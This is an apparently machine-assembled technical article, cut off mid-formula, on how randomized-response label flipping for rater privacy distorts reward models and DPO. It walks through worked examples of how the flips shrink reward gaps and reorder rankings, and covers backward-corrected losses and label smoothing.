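# Learning reward models from deliberately flipped preference labels

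## What a deliberately flipped preference label is

A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. A deliberately flipped preference label is one that a randomizing step has reversed on purpose before anyone trains a model on it. The step reverses each label independently with the same known probability f, called the flip probability, which is below one half. It keeps no record of which labels it reversed. Researchers do this mostly for privacy, because if a quarter of all labels are deliberately wrong, any single label is weak evidence about the person who gave it. The flipped labels also make it harder for a model to learn people's preferences. Because f is known, researchers can calculate quite exactly how much the flipping harms the model and how much of that harm a better training method can undo.

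### Comparisons, rewards and the logistic loss

Preference labels are the basic data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting a language model to what people want after it has learned to imitate text. Each data point consists of a prompt, two answers and one label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The label is a single bit recording that the rater preferred the second answer. Developers collect these labels because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

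A reward model is trained on many such labels to score answers. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward for a given answer to a given prompt, and train the whole model on the comparisons. They later train a language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

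Inferring numerical rewards from binary preference labels requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says the first answer wins with probability σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The first answer therefore has a 50% chance of winning when Δ = 0, 73% when Δ = 1, and 88% when Δ = 2. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about raters that leads to this formula. Each rater compares their own biased valuations of the two answers, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters. Under these assumptions, 27% of raters pick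 the lower-reward answer at Δ = 1 because their biases outweigh the reward gap.

Training minimizes the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the observed label. This loss is ℓ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)) if the label names the first answer and ℓ(−Δ) if it names the second.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1.5 and 0.5, so that Δ = 1. A label for the first answer costs 0.31 and a label for the second costs 1.31. Now suppose the rater chose the first answer and the randomizer reversed the label. The loss jumps from 0.31 to 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together although the rater agreed with the model. Over many such pairs the flips change the odds in a simple way. Let p be the intended probability, the chance that the first answer wins before flipping, and q the observed probability, its chance afterwards. The first answer wins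 after flipping if it won and the label survived, or if it lost and the label did not, so

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.25 and p = 0.73, q comes to 0.62.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The difference between two answers' implicit rewards replaces Δ in the same logistic loss, so a flipped label affects the DPO loss exactly as it affects a reward model's loss.

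### Randomized response

The flipping procedure dates from 1965, when Stanley Warner's paper *Randomized Response* proposed a way to survey people about things they would rather not tell a stranger. The respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. The pointer lands on group A with a known probability and on group B otherwise, and the respondent says only whether it landed on their own group. Warner also gave a statistically equivalent version that is simpler to describe, in which the respondent makes a statement that is true with a known probability and false otherwise. People now apply this second version to preference labels.

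The total is reliable even though no individual answer is. If a share s of respondents report belonging to group A and each report is false with probability f, then (s − f)/(1 − 2f) is an unbiased estimate of the true share. This estimate is noisier than one from truthful reports. For an evenly split population and reports that are true three times in four, Warner needed about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 truthful ones. At f = 1/2 the reports carry no information. Above 1/2 they become informative again, since a person who lies 80% of the time is as informative as one who lies 20% of the time, so f can be kept below one half without loss.

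Warner hoped the noise would lead people to answer honestly. In one of his examples, 60% of the population belongs to group A, and a tenth of the others falsely claim to when an interviewer asks directly. With 1,000 respondents, the mean squared error of randomized response is about a fifth of the ordinary survey's if 90% of statements are true, but 3.4 times the ordinary survey's if 60% are. Both figures assume that the spinner makes everyone cooperate, which Warner left as an empirical question.

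Computer scientists later gave the protection a precise measure, differential privacy. In its local form, applied to a label, the requirement is that no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other. The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and smaller means more private. "Local" means that randomization happens before the learner sees anything; central schemes instead let the learner see the true labels and add noise during training. Randomized response meets the local requirement, and the proof takes two lines:

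A report of "first" has probability 1 − f if the rater chose the first answer, and f if the rater chose the second.

The ratio (1 − f)/f is at most e^ε exactly when f ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε), and a report of "second" gives the same condition by symmetry.

The flip probability f is set to the smallest value the guarantee allows, 1/(1 + e^ε). Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, teaches a version that needs only two coins. The respondent answers truthfully if the first coin lands tails and lets the second coin pick the answer if it lands heads. The answer is false a quarter of the time, so a true answer is three times as likely as a false one, and the privacy budget ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

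| Privacy budget ε | Flip probability f | Largest shift in an observer's odds (e^ε) | An even guess becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 times | 95% |

The last two columns follow from a result in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The result assumes an adversary who knows the prompt and both answers but not the rater's choice. Seeing the output multiplies or divides the adversary's prior odds on that choice by at most e^ε. At ε = 3 this gives any one rater only weak protection, since 19 labels in 20 are true.

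The guarantee holds however the reports are later used, including for any number of training passes, as long as the training code never touches the original labels. The randomizer has to randomize each label only once and store the result, because budgets add up. Randomizing the same label again for each of ten passes at ε = 1 uses a total budget of 10, and an observer could guess the original label by taking the majority of the ten reports. Budgets also add up across labels. If one rater's ten labels all bear on the same political opinion, that opinion has ten times less protection than the table shows.

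A more complex randomizer would not help much here. For yes-or-no answers, randomized response gives the least noisy estimate of any binary scheme with the same local guarantee, according to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026). Its advantage is less clear with more than two options, because it treats all the wrong options alike. According to *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), this wastes information on an ordered scale, where some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others.

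### Why flip on purpose

The main reason to flip labels deliberately is to protect raters' privacy, and the label needs this protection more than the text does. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) apply randomized response to preference labels because the prompts usually come from public collections, whereas the choice expresses the rater's own preference. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a summarization dataset in which the prompt is a public Reddit post, a model wrote both summaries, and only the choice between them comes from the rater. On a politically charged prompt, that choice can expose the rater's beliefs or group membership, which may lead to harassment or discrimination at work.

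The argument fails when the prompts come from users' private conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore protects the prompt, answers and label together. It notes that much of the recent literature protects only the label, and that randomized response is the standard method for doing so.

Some researchers flip labels to make simulated raters more realistic, rather than to protect anyone. Human raters are inconsistent, and a language model standing in for them can be too consistent, so *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) flips 25% of its simulated raters' choices. Others flip labels to test how much bad data a training method can tolerate. Sun and colleagues varied annotation noise over six levels, in more than 12,000 training runs, to compare Bradley-Terry reward models with simpler classifiers. An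 experimenter who adds the noise also knows the correct labels, which are rarely known for a dataset collected from people.

### How flips differ from mistakes and attacks

Raters also make mistakes of their own, and these behave differently from deliberate flips. Nobody knows how often they occur, and the rate usually depends on the pair. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is more likely to be right when the reward gap is larger, which seems hard to dispute. In one of their examples, two answers have rewards drawn from the same normal distribution, and raters get 67% of the labels right. When the product of the rater's skill and the spread of the rewards is about three times as large, they get 84% right. A dataset's error rate therefore depends on both the raters and the answer pairs, so a developer cannot measure it once and assume it holds for new data. Raters also differ from one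 another, and Liu and colleagues note that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others.

A deliberate flip, by contrast, is as likely to affect an obvious pair as a close one. The Bradley-Terry model can fit errors that become rarer as the reward gap grows, because they can look just like smaller reward gaps. But when labels are flipped at a constant rate f, even a vastly better answer wins at most 1 − f of the time, while the model's predicted probability approaches 1 as the gap grows.

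Label corruption by an attacker is worse than known flips. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) analyses known flips alongside corruption in which a small share of labels comes from an arbitrary, unknown distribution. In its error bounds, the term for known flips shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the term for corruption does not, because corrupted labels can all bias the result in the same direction. If the corruption comes after the flips, its term is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), where f is the flip probability, or about 2.2 at a privacy level of ε = 1.

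### What there is to recover

People who correct for flips can mean quite different things when they say they want the intended ordering back. For example, three answers, A, B and C, might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

The least demanding goal is to pick the right winner in each pair, which requires only that the learned reward gap have the same sign as the true one. Researchers usually report this as accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model gets right.

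A ranking of all the answers is correct only if every pair is in the right order, including pairs that no rater saw. A reward model can order 95% of pairs correctly and still rank the wrong answer first, which is a problem for a developer who samples a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, study recovering the top few items and recovering the full ranking as separate problems, and treat both as easier than estimating the underlying scores.

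The gaps between those scores are the hardest target. A model that gives A, B and C rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 ranks them correctly, but it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time when the true figure is 88%. Sun and colleagues argue that such errors are often harmless, since choosing the best answer requires only the order. The errors matter more in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where the ideal language model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward divided by penalty strength. Shrinking all the rewards to 40% therefore has the same effect as making the penalty two and a half times stronger. A developer can correct for this by retuning the penalty if every gap has shrunk by the same proportion, but no single setting will work if large gaps have shrunk more than small ones.

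In all three senses, "intended" refers to what the raters answered, which may not be true or good. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. With f = 0.25, the wrong answer wins 60% of the labels after flipping, and a perfect correction brings this back to 70%. The correction removes the errors introduced by the randomizer but leaves those made by the raters.

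## What flips do to a reward model trained in the usual way

The usual training method minimizes the logistic loss on the flipped labels as if they were clean. A developer might do this without knowing about the flips, or in the hope that they will average out. With enough labels, the model still identifies the preferred answer in a single pair, but the reward gap between the two answers comes out too small, and large gaps shrink more than small ones. When a model has to fit many pairs, this uneven shrinkage can put answers in the wrong order.

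### How much each gap shrinks

Take one pair that raters have compared a very large number of times, and suppose the reward model can give it any gap d. The first answer wins a share q of the flipped labels, so the average loss per label is

qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d).

The derivative of this with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. Solving for d gives the gap that usual training converges to:

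d = log(q/(1 − q)).

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for reward models and for DPO.

Recall that q = f + (1 − 2f)p, where p is the first answer's chance of winning before the flips. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2).

Because 1 − 2f is between zero and one, q is on the same side of one half as p, but closer to it. The learned gap therefore has the same sign as the true one but is smaller. At f = 0.2, for example, a 90–10 split among raters becomes 74–26.

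The learned gap also has a ceiling of log((1 − f)/f), because q is at most 1 − f. For randomized response with privacy budget ε, (1 − f)/f equals e^ε, so the ceiling is ε. If a developer promises raters ε = 1, no directly fitted pair in the reward model will have a gap above 1.

Substituting p = σ(Δ) gives the learned gap in terms of the true one:

d = log( ((1 − f)e^Δ + f) / (f·e^Δ + 1 − f) ).

| True gap Δ | Learned gap, f = 0.1 | Learned gap, f = 0.2 | Learned gap, f = 0.4 |
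|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Very small gaps shrink to a fraction 1 − 2f of their true size, and larger gaps shrink further. At f = 0.2, a true gap of 0.5 keeps 59% of its size and a true gap of 4 keeps 33%. True gaps of 4 and 6 come out as 1.32 and 1.38, so the model barely separates a good answer from an excellent one. These figures assume unlimited data and a model that fits each pair exactly. Trained networks meet neither condition, and a later section reports the margins measured in experiments.

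The map from true to learned gap is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse. Wang and colleagues write it as

e^Δ = (e^d − a)/(1 − a·e^d), with a = f/(1 − f).

Near the ceiling this inverse is very sensitive. At f = 0.2, an error of 0.06 in the learned gap can change the inferred true gap from 4 to 6. As Wang and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning also scores new answers that don't come in fixed pairs, so the formula can't be applied to them. The methods in the next two sections therefore put the correction into the training loss.

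### Why the learned gaps no longer add up

A reward model gives every answer a single score, so the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The shrunken gaps no longer add up this way, as the true gaps do by definition, because a large gap loses a bigger share of its size than the two smaller gaps that make it up.

Xu and colleagues prove that labels which followed a Bradley-Terry model before flipping no longer follow one afterwards. Their example has three items with rewards spaced log 2 apart, and f = 1/3. Before flipping, each item beats the next one down with odds of 2 to 1, and the best beats the worst with odds of 4 to 1. After flipping, each item beats the next one down with probability 5/9, or odds of 5 to 4, and the best beats the worst with probability 3/5, or odds of 3 to 2. Odds multiply along a chain in a Bradley-Terry model, so two steps of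 5 to 4 would give odds of 25 to 16. That is about 1.56 rather than 1.5, so no set of three rewards produces all three probabilities.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general test for this. Bradley-Terry rewards can fit a collection of preference probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The example fails because its loop sums to 0.22 + 0.22 − 0.41, or about 0.04. Any three answers with different rewards fail in the same way if raters compare all three pairs, because the curve of learned against true gaps bends downwards for all positive gaps.

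Xu and colleagues conclude that anyone who treats the flipped labels as ordinary Bradley-Terry data will make significant errors. They are right about the size of the score gaps, since a gap of 0.69 between neighboring items is estimated as 0.22. But the model still fits the flipped labels closely in their three-item example. Adding the two estimated gaps predicts that the best item beats the worst in 61% of the flipped labels, and the actual figure is 60%. Human votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even without deliberate flips. Xing tested 15,001 votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and rejected every possible set of scores at the 1% level. The best fit still lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. By Xing's approximation, the loss in the three-item example is about a hundredth of that.

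When no set of rewards fits every pair, training has to compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed preference probability and the model's prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often raters compared it, so the scores fit the log odds of frequently compared pairs more closely, and rarely compared pairs have little effect. These weights make no difference in the limit when the labels are clean Bradley-Terry labels, because one set of rewards fits every pair, but with flipped labels the learned rewards depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

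### How the order can reverse

A small example shows how bad this can get. Four answers to one prompt have true rewards A = 4, B = 3.8, D = 1.9 and C = 0. Raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. The flip probability is 0.2 and the number of labels is unlimited.

| Comparison | True gap | Flipped labels won by the better answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 4 | 78.9% | 1.32 |
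| B over D | 1.9 | 72.2% | 0.95 |
| D over C | 1.9 | 72.2% | 0.95 |

With C's reward set to zero, the learned reward is 1.32 for A and about 1.91 for B, the sum of B's two steps. The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better. This happens because the model learned A's advantage over C in one large step and B's in two medium ones, and the large step shrank more.

More labels of the same kind only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. A goodness-of-fit test would not reveal the error, because the three comparisons form a chain with no closed loop, and by Xing's criterion a Bradley-Terry model then fits the flipped labels perfectly. The learned rewards do predict that B would beat C in 87% of flipped labels, which a developer who knows f could recognize as a symptom, since no answer can win more than 80% of them. The prediction can go that high because the ceiling of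 1.39 applies only to gaps the model fits directly, and a sum of several such gaps can exceed it.

Direct comparisons of A and B correct the order if there are enough of them. The two answers are close, so A wins only 53% of their flipped labels, and this weak evidence has to outweigh the chain. If raters compare A with B as often as they compare each of the other three pairs, B still leads by about 0.02. A takes the lead once there are about 23% more A–B labels than labels for each other pair. With fewer, the model misorders A and B even though most of their labels are correct. With a very large number of A–B labels, A leads by 0.12, the shrunken version of its true lead of 0.2.

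Uneven comparisons can do the same damage when the model is a poor fit for some reason other than flipping. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a language model with a single adjustable parameter, which is too simple to represent every preference. DPO put the best answer last when there were 50 comparisons between the two lesser answers and only 5 for each pair that included the best one. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward instead.

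### When the order is safe

The ranking survives the flips if raters compare every pair of answers equally often. This follows from counting wins.

Let W be the sum of an answer's expected shares of wins against each of the others, before any labels are flipped. With m answers, W lies between 0 and m − 1. A higher true reward raises an answer's chance of winning against every opponent, so ordering the answers by W is the same as ordering them by true reward. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that this holds for any strictly increasing function from reward gap to win probability, not only the logistic one.

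Flipping changes each single probability from p to f + (1 − 2f)p, so it changes the total to

f(m − 1) + (1 − 2f)W.

Flips apply the same increasing linear function to every answer's expected total of wins, so they preserve the order of the totals. In the example above, if raters compared all six pairs equally often, the expected totals would be 2.42 wins out of three for A and 2.30 for B. At f = 0.2 these become 2.05 and 1.98, so A is still ahead of B.

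A Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their win totals. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives a proof and credits the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. The model predicts more wins for answers with higher scores, so an answer with more observed wins must have a higher score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use the same relationship for a fit with a penalty on large scores.

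This argument doesn't require raters to follow a Bradley-Terry model. When the numbers of comparisons are equal, usual training gives the same ranking with or without flips, whether or not that ranking is good. Xing gives an example of a bad ranking. Raters compare three answers equally often, and the majority is right on each pair, but they notice the difference between the second-best and worst answers far more easily than any other. The fit then ranks the second-best answer first, with or without flips, because it has the most wins.

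The condition is hard to meet in practice. Even in data from a large public arena, only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 language models remained after Xing dropped ties and kept only connected pairs with at least 100 votes. Reward data are much sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observe in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that raters typically compare a given answer with only one other. The labels then don't show how answers from different pairs rank against each other, so a reward model has to infer this from features the answers share, such as length, tone or factual content.

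There is a second safe case for models of this kind. Suppose the true reward and the reward model are both weighted sums of the same features. Flipping means that the model assumes the wrong curve between reward gap and choice probability. Li and Duan (1989) found in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* that regression with such a wrong curve can still recover the weights up to a common factor if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the expected loss has a proper minimum, and the features satisfy a symmetry condition. For preference data, the condition is that the expected value of any weighted sum of the feature differences, given the true reward gap, is a linear function of that gap. Elliptical distributions, such as the normal, have this property.

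For any candidate set of weights, we can replace the predicted gap for each pair with the average predicted gap over all pairs that have the same true gap. This can't increase the expected loss, because the label depends only on the true gap and the loss is convex. The symmetry condition makes the averaged prediction a constant multiple of the true gap (with no added constant if the order of the two answers is random). Some multiple of the true weights is therefore at least as good as any other weights. The best multiple is positive because most labels still favor the better answer after the flips.

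In this case the order is right and every gap shrinks by the same factor. If true gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and f = 0.2, the factor is about 0.42. The predicted gaps have no ceiling, so a true gap of 10 comes out as about 4.2. It helps here that a linear model can't bend its predictions to follow the flipped labels on extreme pairs. But the features of real answers may not come close to an elliptical distribution. A feature such as "the answer is a refusal" takes only two values, and the last example in this argument shows the effect a few oddly placed pairs can have.

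### Label noise and convex boosting

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) studies boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss. Long and Servedio proved that for any such loss and any flip probability between zero and one half, there is a small dataset on which the method classifies every example correctly when trained without flips, but gets half of them wrong when trained with flips. Stopping the training early or limiting the size of the weights does not prevent this. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) notes that the result covers the logistic loss, which LogitBoost uses.

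Their dataset has only four examples, two of them identical. Each example translates directly into a pair of answers that differ on two features, with the first answer always better. The original construction does not specify the size of the small differences. With a size of 0.05 and f = 0.2, the usual training with the logistic loss converges to weights of about 1.64 on the first feature and 2.60 on the second.

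| Pair | Difference on feature 1 | Difference on feature 2 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 each |
| Remaining pair | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

A positive weight on feature 1 and none on feature 2 would order all four pairs correctly. Without flips, training can keep increasing that weight. With flips, the ideal gap for every pair is the ceiling of 1.39. Giving the small pairs that gap through feature 1 alone would take a weight of about 28, and each flipped label on the easy pair would then add about 28 to the loss. The loss is lower if the first weight stays low and feature 2 also gets some weight. This greatly raises the gap of the last pair but pushes the gaps of the two identical pairs slightly below zero, so the model orders those two pairs incorrectly.

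The clean labels in Long and Servedio's proof are always right, whereas Bradley-Terry raters sometimes prefer the worse answer. This makes little difference if the true rewards are large enough. With a true weight of 200 on feature 1, even the smallest true reward gap is 10, so raters almost never choose the worse answer. In this example, a correctly specified linear Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data still gets half of its comparisons wrong because of the flips. This does not contradict Li and Duan, because the example's four isolated points are far from an elliptical distribution.

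In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) blame the linear model for Long and Servedio's result, which people often cite as proof that convex losses can't handle label noise. They designed a boosting algorithm that can also train decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers, and proved that with these it learns the best possible classifier on the same data, whatever the noise level (conference version: *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, 2023). Long and Servedio had already explained in their own paper that a model that can represent any function can give all examples the same low confidence, so that no flipped label produces an especially large loss.

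This seems right, and it determines how far the result applies to reward models. A linear layer on top of fixed features is vulnerable to the failure, but a large network trained end to end is much less vulnerable because it can fit the easy pair and the small pairs separately. Long and Servedio also constructed a worst case for each noise level, and their theorem doesn't show how often real data resemble it.

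However, a more flexible model would still show the four-answer reversal, because the model in that example could already give each answer any reward. Its only restriction was that each answer gets one score, as in any reward model.

### What smaller gaps do to a language model

If a reward model ranks answers correctly but makes the gaps between their scores too small, a developer who samples n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one still gets the best of them, because that choice depends only on the ranking.

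Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty does lose something, because it uses the values. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the best policy (the probabilities the trained model gives to its answers) is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and r(y) is the reward of answer y. Training thus multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β). Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, the true gap is 4, and β is 1. With the true rewards, the trained model gives the good answer 86% of the time. At f = 0.2 the gap shrinks to 1.32, and it gives the good answer only 29% of the time.

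Lowering β is the natural remedy, but no single value restores every gap. Setting it to 0.6 restores the effect of very small gaps almost exactly, but the good answer in the example then appears only 50% of the time. Setting it to 0.33 restores the large gap but makes a true gap of 0.5 act like one of 0.9, so minor differences have too much effect. In Li and Duan's linear case, by contrast, one value of β restores every gap.

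DPO has the same problem, and it has no separate reward model to adjust. Wang and colleagues show that its implicit reward gap converges to the same log(q/(1 − q)). For a pair that training fits exactly, the odds of one answer over the other therefore can't change by more than a factor of exp(ε/β), however strongly raters agree. At ε = 1 and β = 1, that factor is 2.7. As a result, the policy stays too close to the starting model. Most of the harm is on prompts where that model's usual answer is bad, with little on prompts where it already gives good answers.

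## Correcting the loss with an unbiased estimator

A developer who knows the flip probability f can correct the training loss without knowing which labels were flipped. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the rater's real choice. Minimizing it with unlimited data recovers the true reward gaps, and therefore the order of the answers. The method can fail badly when data is limited, because the corrected loss has no lower bound. A flexible network can keep reducing it indefinitely by growing more confident in the observed labels, including the flipped ones.

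### Two equations and their solution

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out the correction for two-class classifiers in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extended it to any number of classes and called it the "backward correction" because it goes one step back in the process that produced the noisy labels.

Take a pair to which the reward model gives the gap Δ. Let L₁ be the corrected loss when the observed label names the first answer, and L₂ the corrected loss when it names the second. A rater's real choice survives with probability 1 − f, so the averages come out right if

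(1 − f)L₁ + fL₂ = ℓ(Δ) when the rater chose the first answer, and

fL₁ + (1 − f)L₂ = ℓ(−Δ) when the rater chose the second.

Multiply the first equation by 1 − f and the second by f, then subtract. L₂ drops out, and since (1 − f)² − f² = 1 − 2f, what remains is

L₁ = [(1 − f)ℓ(Δ) − fℓ(−Δ)]/(1 − 2f).

L₂ is the same expression with the sign of Δ reversed.

For the earlier pair with scores 1.5 and 0.5, Δ = 1. With f = 0.25, the corrected loss is −0.19 instead of 0.31 for a label favoring the first answer, and 1.81 instead of 1.31 for a label favoring the second. If the rater chose the first answer, the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, exactly the loss on the clean label. The negative loss is intended, because lowering the loss on labels that agree with the model offsets the increase when a flip makes a label disagree.

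The same correction can be made to the label instead of the loss. Write z = 1 for a label that names the first answer and z = 0 for one that names the second. The ordinary loss is zℓ(Δ) + (1 − z)ℓ(−Δ), and replacing z by

(z − f)/(1 − 2f)

gives the corrected loss. This is Warner's estimator applied to one respondent. At f = 0.25 it turns 1 and 0 into 1.5 and −0.5. A true 1 then averages 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and a true 0 averages 0.

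The correction needs only the flipped label and f, so it can be applied before the data reach whoever trains the model. Xu and colleagues propose that the platform collecting the comparisons debias them and release the result. Their users choose their own privacy budgets, so the platform corrects each label using that label's flip probability, then applies a weighting step to limit the effect of the differences in privacy. This step makes sense because the correction stretches labels a great deal when privacy is strong. At f = 0.4, for example, 1 and 0 become 3 and −2.

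With unlimited data, the correction removes the failures described in the previous section. In the four-answer example, the corrected labels average to the clean win rates, so the model learns to score A above C by 4 and B above C by 1.9 + 1.9 = 3.8. It therefore ranks A above B, even though nobody compared them directly.

### The logistic case, and why label smoothing does the opposite

For the logistic loss the formula becomes much simpler. Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, the corrected loss is

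ℓ(Δ) − [f/(1 − 2f)]Δ,

where Δ now stands for the gap in favor of whichever answer the observed label names. The correction is a constant bonus for every unit of gap in the direction of the label.

Label smoothing is a common technique for making classifiers less confident. Instead of training towards 1 and 0, the developer trains towards 1 − f and f. It may look like a natural response to known flips, since a label that is true 80% of the time seems to deserve a target of 0.8. But the loss is then (1 − f)ℓ(Δ) + fℓ(−Δ), which simplifies to

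ℓ(Δ) + fΔ.

The extra term has the opposite sign, so smoothing penalizes the gaps that backward correction rewards. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the first answer and f = 0.2, so that 74% of the flipped labels name it:

| Training method | Loss per label | Win rate the model fits | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | ℓ(Δ) − 0.33Δ | 90% | 2.20 (the true gap) |
| Usual training | ℓ(Δ) | 74% | 1.05 |
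| Label smoothing | ℓ(Δ) + 0.2Δ | 64% | 0.59 |

In the limit, smoothing by f has the same effect as randomly flipping the labels a second time. In this example, that is equivalent to flipping them once with probability 0.32.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that this opposition holds for any number of classes. Label smoothing and backward correction both combine the loss on the observed label with the average loss over all possible labels, but smoothing adds that average and backward correction subtracts it.

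Yet smoothing helped in their experiments. They replaced 20% of the training labels in image datasets with random ones and measured accuracy on clean test labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a network with standard training reached 57.1%. Light smoothing raised this to 60.7%, while backward correction at the same setting lowered it to 53.9%. Backward correction beat standard training only at stronger settings.

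The explanation is that smoothing makes the network reproduce fewer of the wrong labels it was trained on. Without smoothing, it reproduced 18% of them and gave the true category for 40% of the mislabeled pictures. With stronger smoothing, it reproduced 8% and gave the true category for 53%. Lukasik and colleagues show that for linear models the added term pulls all weights towards zero, much like an ordinary penalty on large weights. Smoothing therefore helps when the main problem is that a network memorizes its training labels and the goal is only to pick the right category.

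The size of a reward model's gaps also matters, and the case for smoothing is weaker there. Lukasik and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Light smoothing left it almost unchanged, at 0.108 against 0.111 for usual training, and stronger smoothing raised it to 0.156. Backward correction did worse at both settings, at 0.214 and 0.266. In theory, with unlimited data, backward correction is the only one of the three methods that gets the probabilities right, so these networks were evidently far from that limit.

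### Corrected losses for preference data

Chowdhury and colleagues arrived at the backward-corrected loss by a different route in their 2023 work on private reward estimation. Flipping shrinks the log odds of a label, so they looked for a pair of scores, one for each possible observed label, whose log odds would equal the clean value Δ. They chose

σ(Δ)^(1 − f)/σ(−Δ)^f for the first answer, and

σ(−Δ)^(1 − f)/σ(Δ)^f for the second.

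Dividing the first score by the second gives σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ), which equals e^Δ. The scores are not probabilities, because they can exceed 1. At Δ = 1 and f = 0.25, for example, the first score is 1.10, so its negative logarithm is below zero. That negative logarithm is (1 − 2f) times the backward-corrected loss, so both losses favor the same rewards.

The loss is also easy to minimize when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the outputs of a pretrained language model's next-to-last layer. Subtracting a straight line from a convex function leaves its curvature unchanged, so the corrected logistic loss is convex for every privacy budget ε above zero. Chowdhury and colleagues proved the corresponding property for the ordinary likelihood of the flipped labels, the basis of forward correction, only when ε exceeds a bound on the largest gap the model can express. Correction can make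 some other losses non-convex, but Natarajan and colleagues prove that it preserves convexity if the original loss has the same curvature for both labels. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss of support vector machines does not.

Chowdhury and colleagues also give a version that reads each comparison once. It starts with all weights at zero. For each comparison it moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' features, by a step proportional to

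z − [f + (1 − 2f)σ(Δ)].

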